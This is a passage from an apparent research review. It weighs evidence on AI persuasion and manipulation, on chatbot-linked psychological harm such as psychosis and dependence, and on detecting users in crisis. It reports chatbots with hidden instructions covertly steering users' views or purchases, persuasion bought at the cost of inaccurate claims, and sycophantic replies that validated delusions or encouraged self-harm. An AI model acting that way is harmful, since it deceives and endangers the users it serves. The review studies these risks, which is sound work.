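The propensity figures are less reliable than the efficacy figures. The judging model did well on clear examples but matched human raters on only 57% of a deliberately difficult set. Simulated users also drew more than twice as many manipulative responses as real people did, so testing only with simulated users could give developers a misleading rate. Propensity also varies between different developers' models. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026)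 found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for things like radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request.

If the tactics added so little, most of the effect the study measured was probably ordinary persuasion by a model with a hidden purpose. The outcomes were not clearly harmful either. The invested bonus could double, stay the same or halve, and if doubling and halving were equally likely, investing had a higher expected payoff than keeping the bonus.

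### Shifting political opinions

The largest experiments have been on political persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 issues. Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, led the study, which was later published in *Science*. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved agreement with a policy by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale. In an earlier round with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

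Using ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points, less than the 3.5-point gap between two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. The best strategy, supplying plenty of facts and evidence, was 27% more persuasive than a plain instruction to persuade.

The researchers also trained a model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and sent participants only that one. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 to 9 points, roughly matching an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A threshold that applied only to the most advanced models would miss this kind of improvement.

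Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most effective methods would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, with about 30% of claims inaccurate. The inaccuracy may be a by-product of these methods rather than the reason they persuade, since telling one model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive.

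Presidential candidates are a harder test, because most voters already have firm opinions about them. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) discusses experiments that Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature*. Among about 2,300 Americans, a short conversation with a chatbot moved support for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained after a month. One of the researchers, David Rand, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. On a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift reached double digits.

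Giving specific evidence was again among the most persuasive strategies. In the US, Canada and Poland, chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, although all the chatbots were told to stick to facts. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect did not depend on hiding its purpose.

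### Better than expert humans

In the UK institute's latest study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) randomly matched 6,923 people with AI or human persuaders. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters by 4.6. The debaters included four world champions, had researched the issues in advance and could win up to £1,000.

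Speed seems to explain much of the advantage. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 55 words and made it wait about 90 seconds before each reply, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Its checkable claims also fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants could barely tell when a partner's claims were false.

This makes it harder to separate manipulation from fair persuasion. Facts give people reasons to change their minds, but nobody can check 37 claims in 15 minutes, and some listeners may simply be impressed by the number. The data can't show whether people considered what the claims said or were swayed by how many there were.

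Five to ten months later, AI's effect had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Signing, giving and buying

Participants can change a rating without committing to anything, so researchers have begun to measure actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 British adults could sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with AI, which averaged seven minutes, raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

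The methods that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Of eight strategies, supplying facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting people to sign. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A test that measures only beliefs could therefore underrate a model that is good at getting people to act on beliefs they already hold.

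The comparison with canvassers included an appeal for Save the Children, in which participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

Shopping comes closer to manipulation because the seller can hide its motive. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. When a search engine ranked the sponsored books higher, 22.4% of people chose one, which is close to chance. When a chatbot actively promoted them, 61.2% did, and fewer than a quarter of those users noticed any bias. Warnings and "Sponsored" labels lowered the figure to 55.5%, which was not a significant reduction.

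Instructing the chatbot to hide its intent made it less effective. It persuaded 40.7% of users, though even fewer noticed. The experiment shows that a chatbot can steer a purchase without the buyer realising, but not that buyers lost anything, because the sponsored books were chosen at random and were presumably as good as the rest.

### Outside the laboratory

Researchers paid nearly all of these participants to have a conversation on a set topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when users choose the topics themselves. They built a chatbot app and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group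 used a normal chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for basic income by about 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade. After five weeks, only a third of its users had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested topics, but 40% of users still never encountered the subject. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign of an effect building up over time.

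Reaching people also costs money. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates from simulations that AI persuasion costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That is a useful saving for a campaign but not a transformative one, although the estimate predates the latest models.

In most of the experiments, participants also heard only one side before answering questions, whereas voters hear from opponents, journalists and relatives. A rival campaign can use the same models, and if both sides persuade equally well, much of the effect may cancel out.

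These limits offer less protection in a private conversation. The user with the secret mission raises the subject every night, giving the chatbot repeated chances to influence them, and the friends who might have argued back are gone. None of these experiments tested a situation like this. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that changes in moral judgments lasted about two weeks, but its follow-up included only 47 people, none of whom reported a history of mental disorder.

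### From effect size to people changed

A rough calculation shows how much depends on reach. Suppose the owner of a chatbot wants to change opinions on basic income among 10 million users who currently disagree with the owner. The number of people who change sides is:

people changed = users × share who have the conversation × change in support among them

If all 10 million users had an open conversation like the one in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, 2.1 million people would move (10,000,000 × 1 × 0.21). If only 5% chose to have it, 105,000 would move. Covert persuasion would move a similar number, 100,000 (10,000,000 × 0.01), because the 1-point effect already includes users who never encountered the subject. The margin of error on that estimate is wide, from 160,000 people moving the wrong way to 370,000 moving the right way.

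Many of these people would probably change back. If the effect faded as much as it did in the UK institute's follow-up, about 15% of the 105,000, or roughly 16,000 people, would remain changed.

The number of users and the 5% are invented. The calculation also assumes that these users respond like the average participant, that opinions on basic income fade at the same rate as opinions on British policies, and that nobody argues back. Even if those assumptions hold, it only estimates how many people change their opinions. To estimate harm, a developer would also need to know how many of those people did something they would regret and how badly it affected them, which none of these studies measured.

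### What would show that a model had crossed the threshold

Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its manipulation threshold. Its researchers found a substantial change in financial choices, but about a dollar was at stake, far from the severe harm the threshold requires. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, describes the company's materials as a way to measure manipulation "in the real world", but warns that behaviour in the study does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

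A convincing positive result would come from an experiment in which the model's hidden goal clearly conflicted with the participants' interests. A control group would discuss the same subject with an honest model, so that researchers could separate manipulation from the effect of a good conversation. Researchers would measure, over weeks of ordinary use, whether participants took an action with consequences serious enough to regret. The developer would also have to publish in advance how much harm counts as severe.

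That limit would determine how large an effect matters. Suppose a developer defined severe harm as 10,000 people losing most of their savings, and thought that fraudsters using the model could reach two million people. The critical effect would be:

10,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 0.5 percentage points

If 1% of people would lose their savings anyway and the model raised that to 1.5%, an experiment would need about 7,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Google DeepMind's finance groups had about 1,100 people each. A study of that size could easily find no significant effect from a model capable of severe harm, so a negative result is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

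Researchers can't let participants lose their savings, but they could ask participants to commit a larger sum and return it afterwards, or compare victims' losses in real frauds with and without AI. Either method would be a better guide than a one-dollar bonus, though the fraud comparison would lack random assignment.

Supporters of the first view can point out that models already out-argue debating champions, that people act on what models tell them, and that labelling content as AI-generated barely reduces its influence. Manipulators mainly lack an audience, and companies are creating one by building chatbots into phones, shops and companion apps.

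Critics conclude from the same data that ability is the wrong thing to measure. If a small downloadable model can match an older leading one, and results depend mainly on who controls the audience, then testing each new model before release will not reveal much. This fits OpenAI's argument for monitoring after release. Critics can add that providing facts is the most effective way to change opinions, and that a threshold for manipulation should not discourage this unless the facts are false.

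The critics have the better evidence on political opinion, because the one long experiment in ordinary use found little effect. Their case is weaker for fraud, where a criminal needs only a few victims among many targets, and for companion apps, whose users choose to come back every night. Google DeepMind says it is exploring how to ethically test conversations about deeply held personal beliefs, which would bring its experiments closer to how people use companion apps.

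## Whether chatbot use causes psychological harm

People who talk to a companion app every night may be lonelier than other people, but that would not show that the app made them lonely. Three claims are easy to confuse. The weakest is that distressed people use chatbots more, perhaps because a chatbot is available at 3 a.m. A stronger claim is that chatbots worsen some people's existing problems, and the strongest is that they make healthy people ill. All three could be true. If only the weakest is true, companies mainly need to respond well to people in crisis, but if a product makes healthy people ill, companies need to change it for everyone.

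The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found "no clear evidence that chatbot usage causes any particular mental health issue" and noted a lack of systematic studies. Researchers have published several such studies since, but most of the larger ones measure loneliness or dependence rather than illness.

### Trials with and without chatbots

Randomised trials are the best way to separate these claims. The best known is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. For four weeks, 981 people used a chatbot. The researchers assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. None of the assigned conditions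 had a significant effect. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, whichever group they were in.

That last result comes from a randomised trial, but the trial did not randomise how much people used the chatbot. Lonely participants may have had more reason to talk, so the result does not prove that heavy use is harmful. Everyone had a chatbot, so the trial also could not compare using one with going without.

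*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied the chatbot's personality more sharply. The researchers adjusted the internal workings of Llama 3.1 70B, a freely downloadable model, to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user, for instance by expressing emotions or claiming to have had experiences. Each person in a representative sample of 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The warmer versions had no discernible effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and connection) compared with the colder ones. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations, so a large average effect at this dose is very unlikely. But the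 dose was small, and someone who talks to a chatbot for three hours a day uses it for 18 to 36 times as long.

In a smaller trial, summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, researchers asked 183 people either to chat with an AI companion or to play word games every day for three weeks. They found no overall difference in loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming.

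The clearest sign of harm in a trial comes from having people stop using AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked 36 services in their browsers. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. Two weeks after the trial ended, the gap was 0.16. The two-week group also saw more people in person, but their mood and wider wellbeing did not change significantly.

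Participants knew which group they were in, and those who had given up AI for two weeks may have expected to become more sociable. Dropout was also uneven, with 86% of the two-week group completing the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. Even if the result is right, a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation in loneliness is far from lasting damage to mental health. The result is interesting because 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, so the effect did not depend on treating it as a friend.

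Trials of this size can't rule out rare breakdowns. If none of 2,000 participants became psychotic during a month, the true risk could still be as high as about 3 ÷ 2,000, or 0.15%, by the statistical "rule of three". Among 800 million users, that would be 1.2 million people. People who are already losing touch with reality are also unlikely to volunteer for a study and fill in weekly questionnaires.

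### Following users for a year

Studies without random assignment can run longer. *Living with AI Companions* surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after about a year. Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower wellbeing later. It predicted continued heavy use, and people who were still heavily engaged saw others less in person and had lower wellbeing. This indirect effect was tiny. Through continued use, each extra standard deviation of engagement at the start was associated with wellbeing about 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower. Nearly two-thirds of the original users were missing from the follow-up. The researchers also measured later use, social contact and wellbeing in the same survey, so low wellbeing might have come first.

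There is fairly good evidence that distress leads to chatbot use. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. The study found that loneliness may lead people to seek companionship from chatbots, which may then deepen their loneliness. If both effects are real, a simple comparison of users with non-users will exaggerate the harm, because it includes loneliness that users felt before they turned to chatbots.

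### Psychosis in health records

The largest samples on delusions come from clinics. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched mental health notes at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from December 2022 to April 2026 for words related to AI. Among 215,712 patients, they found 28 with a psychotic disorder whose chatbot use appeared to have made their symptoms worse. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and had become the subject of the delusion in six. It had apparently brought on symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases.

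Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, a much higher share than among psychotic patients whose chatbot use looked harmless. Few had been in good health beforehand, since 25 had a history of psychiatric medication and 24 had been outpatients. It is therefore more likely that people are especially vulnerable when an illness is just beginning than that chatbots are making healthy people ill.

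The 28 cases are probably an undercount, since clinicians did not routinely ask about AI. The study also had no comparable group of patients who never used chatbots, so it can't show that psychosis is more common among those who do. A similar search in Denmark covered nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, according to Neuroscience News. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) reports that chatbot use may have harmed 38 of those patients. The Danish search also had no comparison group.

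### Cases that usually have another explanation

Case reports show how a breakdown unfolds, which averages can't. They also show that several things tend to go wrong at once. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a woman who first developed psychosis while immersed in chatbot conversations. She relapsed three months later, when she had stopped her antipsychotic medication, had restarted prescription stimulants and was still using chatbots intensively. Any of the three could have caused the relapse.

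Other reports have similar complications. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man whose chatbot seemed to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but his mania was drug-induced. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already believed that coded messages online were guiding him on a "mission" before he began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports on a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, which had suggested she had supernatural powers. She arrived at hospital with a fever, confusion and total insomnia, so doctors also had to look for a physical illness.

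*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the largest collection of reports, 185 that affected users, relatives and friends sent to a support group. Clinicians judged that 102 described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the beliefs in about half of those. Four reports described a suicide. About a third of the reports mentioned a previous mental illness, but that figure is almost certainly too low, because the form for relatives and friends had no question about it. Previous mental illness was mentioned in 55% of reports by users about themselves and 9% of reports by someone else.

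These people chose to report harm, and nobody verified their accounts. Morrin and colleagues therefore call their work "preliminary signal detection", a drug-safety term for spotting patterns that deserve investigation. One pattern is that, among the 86 reports with a date, harm mostly began between April and September 2025. OpenAI acknowledged in April that an update had made GPT-4o excessively agreeable. But the timing could also reflect the rapid growth in chatbot use, or the fact that the support group began collecting reports in August, when people would have remembered recent events best.

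Moore and colleagues used a model to label 391,562 messages in chatbot logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm. Chatbots flattered or affirmed users in more than 70% of their messages. When users mentioned suicide or self-harm, the chatbot discouraged it or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in about 10%. The researchers excluded logs with no sign of delusion and had none from unharmed users for comparison, so the study can't show whether chatbots flattered harmed users more than others.

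Delusions have long incorporated new technology, which is another reason for caution. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* points out that patients in earlier decades believed radio and television were sending them messages. Chatbots could be supplying the content of delusions that would have developed anyway. The comparison is limited, however, because a chatbot can respond when a user describes a delusion, while a radio or television cannot.

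### How agreement could feed a belief

The leading explanation for delusions is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users when it shouldn't. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that this could mislead even a perfectly logical person. Bayes' rule shows how such a person should respond to a chatbot's agreement:

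new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if the belief is true ÷ chance of agreement if it is false)

If the chatbot would agree either way, the fraction is 1 and the odds should not change. But if a user assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to agree when a belief is true, seven agreeable replies multiply the odds by 2⁷, or 128, and a belief that started at 1 to 100 ends up slightly more likely than not. These numbers are invented, but they show how a user whose only mistake is trusting the chatbot can come to believe something unlikely. The model's most useful result is that restricting the chatbot to true statements reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because the chatbot can still select facts that suit the user's theory.

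Experiments with real people support only part of this. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none for three weeks. Those with the sycophantic chatbot did not become significantly more certain of their views than those with the neutral one, but they were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The topics were everyday dilemmas, so the trial doesn't show what happens when the subject is a secret mission. Researchers have tested such subjects with simulated patients, which shows how a chatbot responds but not how it affects a real patient. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* reports that every tested version of ChatGPT gave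 inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies to psychotic prompts at an unacceptable rate.

### Dependence, long nights and withdrawal

Dependence may develop differently, with people wanting something more while enjoying it less. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people at first rated the warm versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. Yet people were sadder when conversations with the warm versions ended. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of all participants as showing this pattern of growing attachment and falling enjoyment. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 who had a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional. This is an early sign of dependence at most, since the participants' health did not suffer.

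Long conversations are suspected of causing harm partly because OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can weaken in them. Moore and colleagues found that after a message expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long. Such messages might keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed might be more likely to exchange them. Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI had a larger benefit for people who had had their accounts longer, but the benefit did not depend on hours of daily use.

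Chatbot use could plausibly cause psychological harm through lost sleep, but this is almost untested. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* lists disrupted sleep among the changes that may come before a crisis, and about 16% of the reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed mentioned it. Sleeplessness can trigger mania but is also a symptom of it, so a log full of messages sent at 4 a.m. doesn't show which came first. A company could learn more by encouraging a random half of its heavy night-time users to stop at midnight and comparing the two groups a month later.

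The evidence conflicts on whether chatbot use makes people withdraw from others. Giving up AI increased social contact in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, but Ibrahim and colleagues found that sycophantic chatbots did not reduce time spent with others. One possible reason is that the first trial had participants give up AI for everything, and they described asking relatives for recipes and colleagues for ideas instead of asking a chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues only added a conversation about a personal topic every other day. If this is right, some of the isolation people blame on AI companions comes from using ordinary assistants for everyday tasks.

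### Would it have happened anyway?

As with psychotherapy, researchers can rarely answer this for one person, whose life without the chatbot nobody can observe, but they can estimate it for a group. Suppose, with invented figures, that researchers randomly give 10,000 people an agreeable chatbot and another 10,000 one that questions strange beliefs. Over a year, 15 people in the first group and 10 in the second have a psychotic breakdown. The share of cases in the first group that would not otherwise have occurred is:

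(15 − 10) ÷ 15 = one third

Five of the 15 people would have stayed well with the other chatbot, but no test could identify them. The calculation also leaves out anyone who would have become ill anyway but became ill sooner, or more severely, because of the agreeable chatbot.

A chat log can reduce the uncertainty about causation in an individual case. For the user with the secret mission, it would show whether the user or the chatbot first mentioned a mission, how firmly the user believed in it at the start, and whether the chatbot ever expressed doubt. If the chatbot introduced the idea, it supplied the content of the delusion, but the user might still have become ill that spring with a different one.

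### How much proof for which response

Drug safety offers an argument for acting on suspected harm before it is proven. In November 1961 the German maker of thalidomide withdrew the drug within two weeks of a paediatrician's warning that it was causing birth defects, long before anyone understood how. It would have been wrong to wait for a trial. Regulators now collect reports of suspected side effects without asking doctors to prove that the drug caused them.

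Early alarms can also do damage. In 1998 a paper about 12 children suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Vaccination rates in Britain fell and measles returned, although large studies found no link and the journal eventually retracted the paper. A series of 19 chat logs is not obviously better evidence of cause than a series of 12 children, even though the researchers who studied the logs appear to be honest. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review, concludes that the existing evidence can suggest hypotheses but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

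The two histories differ mainly in how much harm a mistake would do, and so do the possible responses to chatbots. Training a model not to confirm delusions has little downside and the company can reverse it, so repeated failures in tests should be enough to justify it, even without proof that anyone has been harmed. Changes that take away something users value, such as capping hours or removing a companion's personality, should require better evidence, because therapy chatbots seem to give some people modest relief and others may get similar help from companions. A company can usually get that evidence by first trying the change on a random group of users.

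Reasonable suspicion is the right standard for a report to a regulator, and the EU's Code of Practice already uses it. A single report proves little, but a regulator with hundreds can notice that they cluster after an update. The number of reports doesn't show how common the harm is, because news coverage prompts more people to come forward and nobody knows how many stayed silent. A cluster should therefore lead to an investigation before any penalty.

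A finding of liability should require the strongest evidence, since it blames a particular company for a particular injury. Civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. If group figures were the only evidence, the chatbot would have to more than double the risk, because otherwise it would account for half the cases or fewer. Some American courts have reasoned this way about drugs and chemicals. In the invented trial above, the risk rose by only half, so an average victim would lose. No study has yet measured how much chatbots raise the risk of psychosis, if they do.

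That makes it hard to justify a finding that a chatbot made a healthy person psychotic. A family has a better case if it claims that the chatbot aggravated an existing illness or encouraged a specific act, because the transcript may show the encouragement and what the person did next. Courts can also ask whether the company responded properly to a crisis, whatever caused it.

### The study that would settle most

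Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their mental health histories and treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. The comparison should show how often illness came before heavy chatbot use. Unless the study also included people who stayed well, it would not show how much chatbot use added to the risk.

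A large developer could find that out through a randomized trial the next time it has a model that is better at questioning delusional beliefs. It could give the model to a random half of consenting users first and let independent researchers link both groups to their health records. Delaying an unproven improvement for some users is much easier to defend than deliberately exposing them to a harmful chatbot. The researchers would count first psychotic episodes, hospital admissions and suicide attempts, and would also record sleep and social contact to test the proposed mechanisms.

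The study would need to be very large. If 45 in 100,000 users of the old model had a first psychotic episode in a year and the new model reduced that to 30, researchers would need about 260,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A university would struggle to recruit that many, but they would be less than 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users. The result would show how much harm the more agreeable model did compared with the less agreeable one. To learn whether people would be better off with no chatbot, researchers would have to repeat the experiment by Zhao and colleagues with far more people and for much longer than two weeks.

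## How reliably warning signs can be detected

All the responses considered so far depend on first detecting that a user may be in trouble. On a service with hundreds of millions of users, classifiers have to do most of this detection, and they can miss people in danger or flag people who are fine.

### OpenAI's published rates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is the usual baseline for how often warning signs appear. The company wrote three guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing what sensitive conversations look like and how a model should and shouldn't respond. The first covers psychosis, mania and milder signs such as an isolated delusion, the second covers suicide and self-harm, and the third covers emotional dependence ("emotional reliance" in OpenAI's terms) and is meant to distinguish it from healthy use.

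| Measure | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages with signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Acceptable answers in automated tests, before and after an October 2025 update | 27%, then 92% | 77%, then 91% | 50%, then 97% |
| Estimated fall in poor answers in live traffic | 65% | 65% | 80% |
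| Fall in poor answers compared with the older GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The user rate for suicide counts only people who gave explicit signs of a possible plan or intention, while the message rate also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Some users appear in more than one column, so adding the columns would overstate the total.

OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly as it revises its definitions and methods, and later figures may not be comparable. It does not appear to have published newer rates, but ChatGPT now has more than one billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the rates have stayed the same, at least 700,000 people a week now show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and at least 1.5 million show signs in each of the other two categories.

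The test scores need more caution than the rates. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that staff built the tests around cases that existing models handled badly, so the error rates don't describe normal traffic. Choosing cases this way also makes a low score for the older model almost certain, which exaggerates the improvement. In the psychosis test, poor answers fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of nearly 90%. OpenAI estimated a 65% reduction in live traffic, and the clinicians found a 39% reduction. The three comparisons used different conversations, and the clinicians' comparison used a different older model, but the automated test shows by far the largest improvement.

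The clinicians also disagreed with each other, with any two agreeing on whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. If they each approved of about half the answers, they would have agreed 50% of the time by chance, which would put their actual agreement roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A score of 92% therefore measures how well the model follows OpenAI's view of good practice, and a fair number of clinicians might grade individual answers differently.

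### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false positives when the condition it looks for is rare. Suppose that 0.07% of 800 million weekly users really are affected, and that a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. The detector's two rates are invented. In one week it would produce:

560,000 × 0.90 = 504,000 correct flags

799,440,000 × 0.01 ≈ 7,994,000 wrong flags

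That is about 8.5 million flagged people, of whom only 6% are true cases. Cutting the rate of wrong flags to 0.1% would raise that share to 39%. A company could raise it further by flagging only the most obvious conversations, but it would miss more true cases, as the last row of this table shows.

| Invented detector | People flagged each week | True cases among them | Affected people missed |
|---|---|---|---|
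| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 8.5 million | 6% | 56,000 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 1.3 million | 39% | 56,000 |
| Catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 416,000 | 81% | 224,000 |

OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. When 6% of flags are correct, a response does more good than harm overall only if it helps each true case about 16 times as much as it harms each person flagged by mistake. When 39% are correct, the benefit needs to be only 1.6 times the harm.

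Kindly asking the user how they have been sleeping easily passes either test. Calling the police on every flag from the first detector would send officers to almost eight million people a week who were not ill. An unexpected police visit can be frightening or even dangerous.

A second check by human reviewers makes flags more reliable but requires many people. Suppose, again with invented figures, that reviewers confirm 90% of the first detector's correct flags and only 5% of its wrong ones. True cases would then make up 53% of the confirmed flags, compared with 6% of the original flags. At five minutes per flag, the work would occupy about 17,700 full-time reviewers. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the software's, which is optimistic when both are assessing the same ambiguous conversation.

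Wrong flags also add up over time. If the first detector wrongly flagged a random 1% of healthy users each week, it would flag about 41% of all healthy users at least once a year. More probably, it would wrongly flag the same people repeatedly, such as horror writers or members of small religious movements. Fewer people would be affected, but a company that contacted them after every flag would become a serious nuisance to them.

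The 0.07% figure has the same problem, because it also depends on a detector. If OpenAI simply counted the users its system flagged, wrongly flagging just 0.035% of users would mean that half of the 560,000 showed no signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI did not publish the error rates behind its estimate, so outsiders can't tell how accurate it is.

### Tests with simulated users

Researchers test how chatbots respond to people in crisis by simulating the users. Typically, one model plays a person with a detailed history, the chatbot replies, and another model grades the replies.

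*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) began with 18 reported cases of serious harm linked to chatbots. The researchers varied the users' age, sex and income to create 2,160 scenarios, then ran each one with four models, producing 157,054 exchanges. The grading model rated 53% of replies to users in difficulty as making the situation better and 37% as making it worse. GPT-5 helped in about 87% of its replies, while Sao10K Euryale, a model popular for companionship and roleplay, helped in about 26%. The models generally did best on depression and suicide and worst on homicide, addiction and psychosis.

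Newer models do better in several tests. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) simulated 30 kinds of user by combining five vulnerabilities, such as mania, with six aims, such as seeking permission for something risky. They ran 810 conversations with nine chatbots and graded concerning behaviour from 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.0, GPT-5 averaged 3.0, and Grok 4 did worst. Newer versions usually scored better than older ones from the same developer, but Grok was an exception.

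In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, published a much larger test with more than 50,000 conversations, 157 simulated users and 77 model versions. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about how real users discuss mental health, which made the simulations more realistic. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The range among the newest models is wide enough that a user's safety still depends heavily on which model they use.

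These tests mostly measure how chatbots treat people in trouble, so a chatbot that treated everyone as suicidal could do well on many of them. Weilnhammer and colleagues did include healthy users and found less concerning behaviour towards them, but that result doesn't show how often the chatbots raised false alarms. Public tests therefore provide the least information about the wrong-flag rate, which matters so much in the calculation above.

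A model used as a judge can agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, the automated judge's scores correlated with clinicians' ratings at 0.49, while two clinicians' ratings of the same exchange correlated at only 0.41. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, found that the judge matched the majority view of its experts in 83.3% of reviewed cases. But as with the MIT incident tracker, matching the experts is limited reassurance when they disagree this much.

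### Recognising a crisis without handling it

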